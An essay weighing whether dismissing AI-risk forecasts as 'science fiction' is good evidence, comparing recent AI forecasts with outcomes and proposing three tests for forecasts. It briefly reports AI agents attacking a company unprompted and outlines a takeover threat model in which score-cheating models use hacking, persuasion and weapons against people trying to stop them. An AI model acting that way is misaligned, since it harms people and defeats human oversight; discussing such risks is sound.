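Many people dismiss warnings about AI as science fiction. In September 2026 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments for AI doom "sci-fi" and "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking" (Gulf News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*). That month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films. As early as April 2023, an AI researcher wrote in New Scientist's *Facing ai extinction* that colleagues had been too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction.

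People who call a forecast "science fiction" may mean that it resembles a story, that nothing like it has happened, that nobody knows how it could happen, or that similar predictions have failed. Some of these are much better evidence against the forecast than others.

### What the phrase can mean

A forecast's resemblance to science fiction is not evidence that it is wrong. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues more carefully that the AI industry has exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. That may explain why people believe the warnings so readily, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are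 true.

The lack of any precedent is evidence against a forecast, but it is weak evidence when the technology is new. In *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, published by the Australian university RMIT in June 2023, RMIT's Lisa Given called the risk "highly speculative" and said it concerned technologies that might never materialise. But an AI takeover would require much stronger models than those of 2023, so its absence then was no surprise. The argument from lack of precedent is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked a company without being asked to.

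The more people have looked for a mechanism without finding one, the more its absence counts against a forecast. Marcus told AFP in 2023 that the existential threats might be overblown, and that he wasn't worried for the time being because the scenarios weren't very concrete (The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023)). Two years later, researchers at RAND examined three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but found that each route would need people to act and to overcome large obstacles. For example, strict safeguards currently prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons, though that could change if armed forces gave AI a part in launch decisions.

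RAND's study is good evidence about those three routes but is less informative about the one that worries Cotra, in which a hidden group of agents gains control of an AI company's research. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, makes a broader objection. He told the Los Angeles Times that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

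The demand for a mechanism is hard for forecasters to meet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the AI companies were acting irresponsibly, admits that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. People say he has no mechanism unless he gives details, which they then say sound like a film.

Failed predictions are good evidence against a new one if they resemble it. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer recalls hiding under a school desk to prepare for nuclear war, and later hearing that nuclear winter and then climate change would kill everyone. This made him sceptical of warnings about AI, though he says that is changing. His record of false alarms is only partly reassuring, because a disaster can be a real risk and still not happen. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 70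 years would still have been about even.

Failed forecasts about AI itself are more relevant. Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes people less reliable forecasters. Critics often cite Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists. In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill thinks Hinton went wrong because he knew about image recognition but not what radiologists do all day. Hinton has since admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*.

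Cantrill's point applies to forecasts of a takeover too. AI researchers know a lot about how models improve, but a takeover would also depend on armies, power grids and governments. Experts on those subjects may not know how capable the models will become.

### Why vivid forecasts deserve suspicion

A critic can fairly object that detail makes a forecast more convincing but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

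A takeover story with many steps can therefore be unlikely as a whole even if each step seems likely, as with Luuk's conditions for a fast catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt any particular story, but a weaker reason to doubt the general outcome, which could come about in other ways. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to a takeover, each with a 3 percent chance, the total chance would be 30 percent.

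The other fair point is that most imagined technologies arrive late or not at all, like the molecular assemblers that Drexler expected by 2015. But this is a reason for scepticism about forecasts in general, and calling a particular forecast science fiction adds little. Suppose that 5 percent of bold forecasts come true, and that people call 90 percent of the failures science fiction but only 60 percent of the successes. A forecast that gets the label then has a 3.4 percent chance of coming true, compared with 5 percent without it. The label would be informative only if people rarely applied it to forecasts that turned out to be right.

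Critics have raised this objection to at least one recent forecast that now looks good. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast about AI in mathematics that Marcus called "pure fantasy". By October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Few people would now call the idea a fantasy, although mathematicians still have to check many of the proofs.

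### How recent forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI careers and forecasting, compared AI predictions from the last 18 months with what happened. Many came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. Todd found that all three groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, though the experts underestimated it least. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

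The leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. But the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five forecasts by September and counted four as wrong. The table lists some of these forecasts beside others that predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

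| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton in 2016: AI outperforms radiologists within five years, so stop training them | There is still a shortage of radiologists | Too fast |
| Musk: AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code in 2025 | It didn't | Too fast |
| Todd in August 2025: AI scores 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 | Too slow |
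| Most of the panel: a three-hour time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | Models reached it in April | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July | Too slow |

The two collections differ partly because of how the forecasts were chosen. The ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme, while the panel had to answer the same questions whether or not the answers were exciting. Five verdicts are also too few to show that 20 percent of AI forecasts in general come true.

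Todd thinks he was too slow partly because he misread low scores. When models improve steadily, going from 2 percent to 4 percent on a test can be as much progress as going from 10 to 20. Someone who sees only a gain of two points will expect the next step to be small too.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that the effect has been small. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very quickly from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly correct, but the second hasn't come true yet. Success with the first is only limited evidence for the second, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed.

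Sceptics have made mistakes too. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was still plenty of time to solve alignment. Sixteen months later, METR estimated that AI was the main cause of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace. Brookings may have described the agents of 2025 fairly, but that description was a poor guide to how much time was left.

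### *AI 2027* and the shift in November

*AI 2027* is a useful test of this objection because many people called it science fiction, yet its story has dates that can be checked. Its authors later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the world had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In 2026 they put the figure nearer 75 percent, and Todd gives a range of 70 to 90. An event predicted for two years after publication would take just over three years at 65 percent, and two years and eight months at 75 percent. That is a real error, but a small one for a forecast that people dismissed as fantasy. The scenario was also too cautious about revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

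In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in about 2031. By July 2026, that date had moved to October 2032. This reversed only a small part of an earlier change, as Sarma and colleagues report that such estimates had fallen from about 50 years away to about five. They also warn that the wording of the question greatly affects the answer. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

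In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means an AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

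Their model had failed badly. They calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. So the group, which had overestimated progress in 2025, then underestimated it for late 2026. Several simple extrapolations now give them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the extrapolations rely on much of the same evidence.

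Christiano also raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration, from 50 percent to about two thirds over two months, according to Infobae. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting (Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). He thinks many of them should have changed their views months earlier.

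These changes shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the main reason for its change, and Mother Jones points out that the people issuing warnings belong to a small community. Mother Jones also describes an OpenAI study that used a measure similar to METR's and found that OpenAI's models were improving only slightly faster than before. If OpenAI's result is more typical of the industry, some of November's forecasts will prove too early.

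### Three questions to ask of a forecast

Since a story-like forecast can be right and a sober one can be wrong, it is better to ask three questions:

1. Does it extend a measured trend at roughly the existing rate?
2. Does it name a mechanism for every important step, including the step from what AI can do to what happens in the world?
3. Does it make interim predictions that could fail before the main one comes due?

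A forecast that passes these tests can still be wrong, but people can argue about its evidence and find out early if it is going wrong. Even a distinguished forecaster's prediction deserves little weight if it fails all three.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament in which AI experts predicted that in about 2030 an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The forecast, which has since been settled, extended a measured trend, because models' scores on easier maths tests were rising quickly. It also had a plausible mechanism, since a computer can check many mathematical answers and reward a model for correct ones. The tournament also asked for forecasts of AI scores on an easier test, so the forecasters could find out early whether they were on track.

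The AI Forecast Ledger records that Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. The forecast passed all three parts of the test and came true about five years early. The experts had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3 percent. Hinton's forecast about radiologists would have failed the part about mechanism, because it went straight from AI reading scans to AI replacing radiologists. These examples don't prove that the test works, since it is easy to explain outcomes that are already known.

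We should ask the same questions about dismissals. Brookings quotes a 2023 claim by LeCun and the computer scientist Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. They name a mechanism, which is that such a system has no contact with the world that words describe. But they give no date by which to check the claim. Perhaps nobody will ever test it as stated, because companies already train their models on images and by trial and error as well.

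Christiano's claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years is still unresolved. It is partly based on measured trends. He cites a test built from freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. AI did acceptable work on it less than 2 percent of the time a year ago and does so about 40 percent of the time now. Nobody has a comparable trend for takeover attempts, and Christiano says there is no reference class from which to calculate the probability.

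He also describes a mechanism in which models that cheat for high scores become far more capable, then use hacking, persuasion, robots or new weapons against people who try to stop them. There is strong evidence that models cheat, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat governments, and Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions is fair when applied to that claim.

The same complaint applies to confident reassurance. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang says of Hinton's 10 percent risk estimate that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Hinton replies that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. If Hinton is right, Huang can't know there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030.

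The interim predictions will be easier to judge. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil, who doubts either will come that soon, told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to beat any game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have got the date wrong. Christiano's three years run until November 2029.
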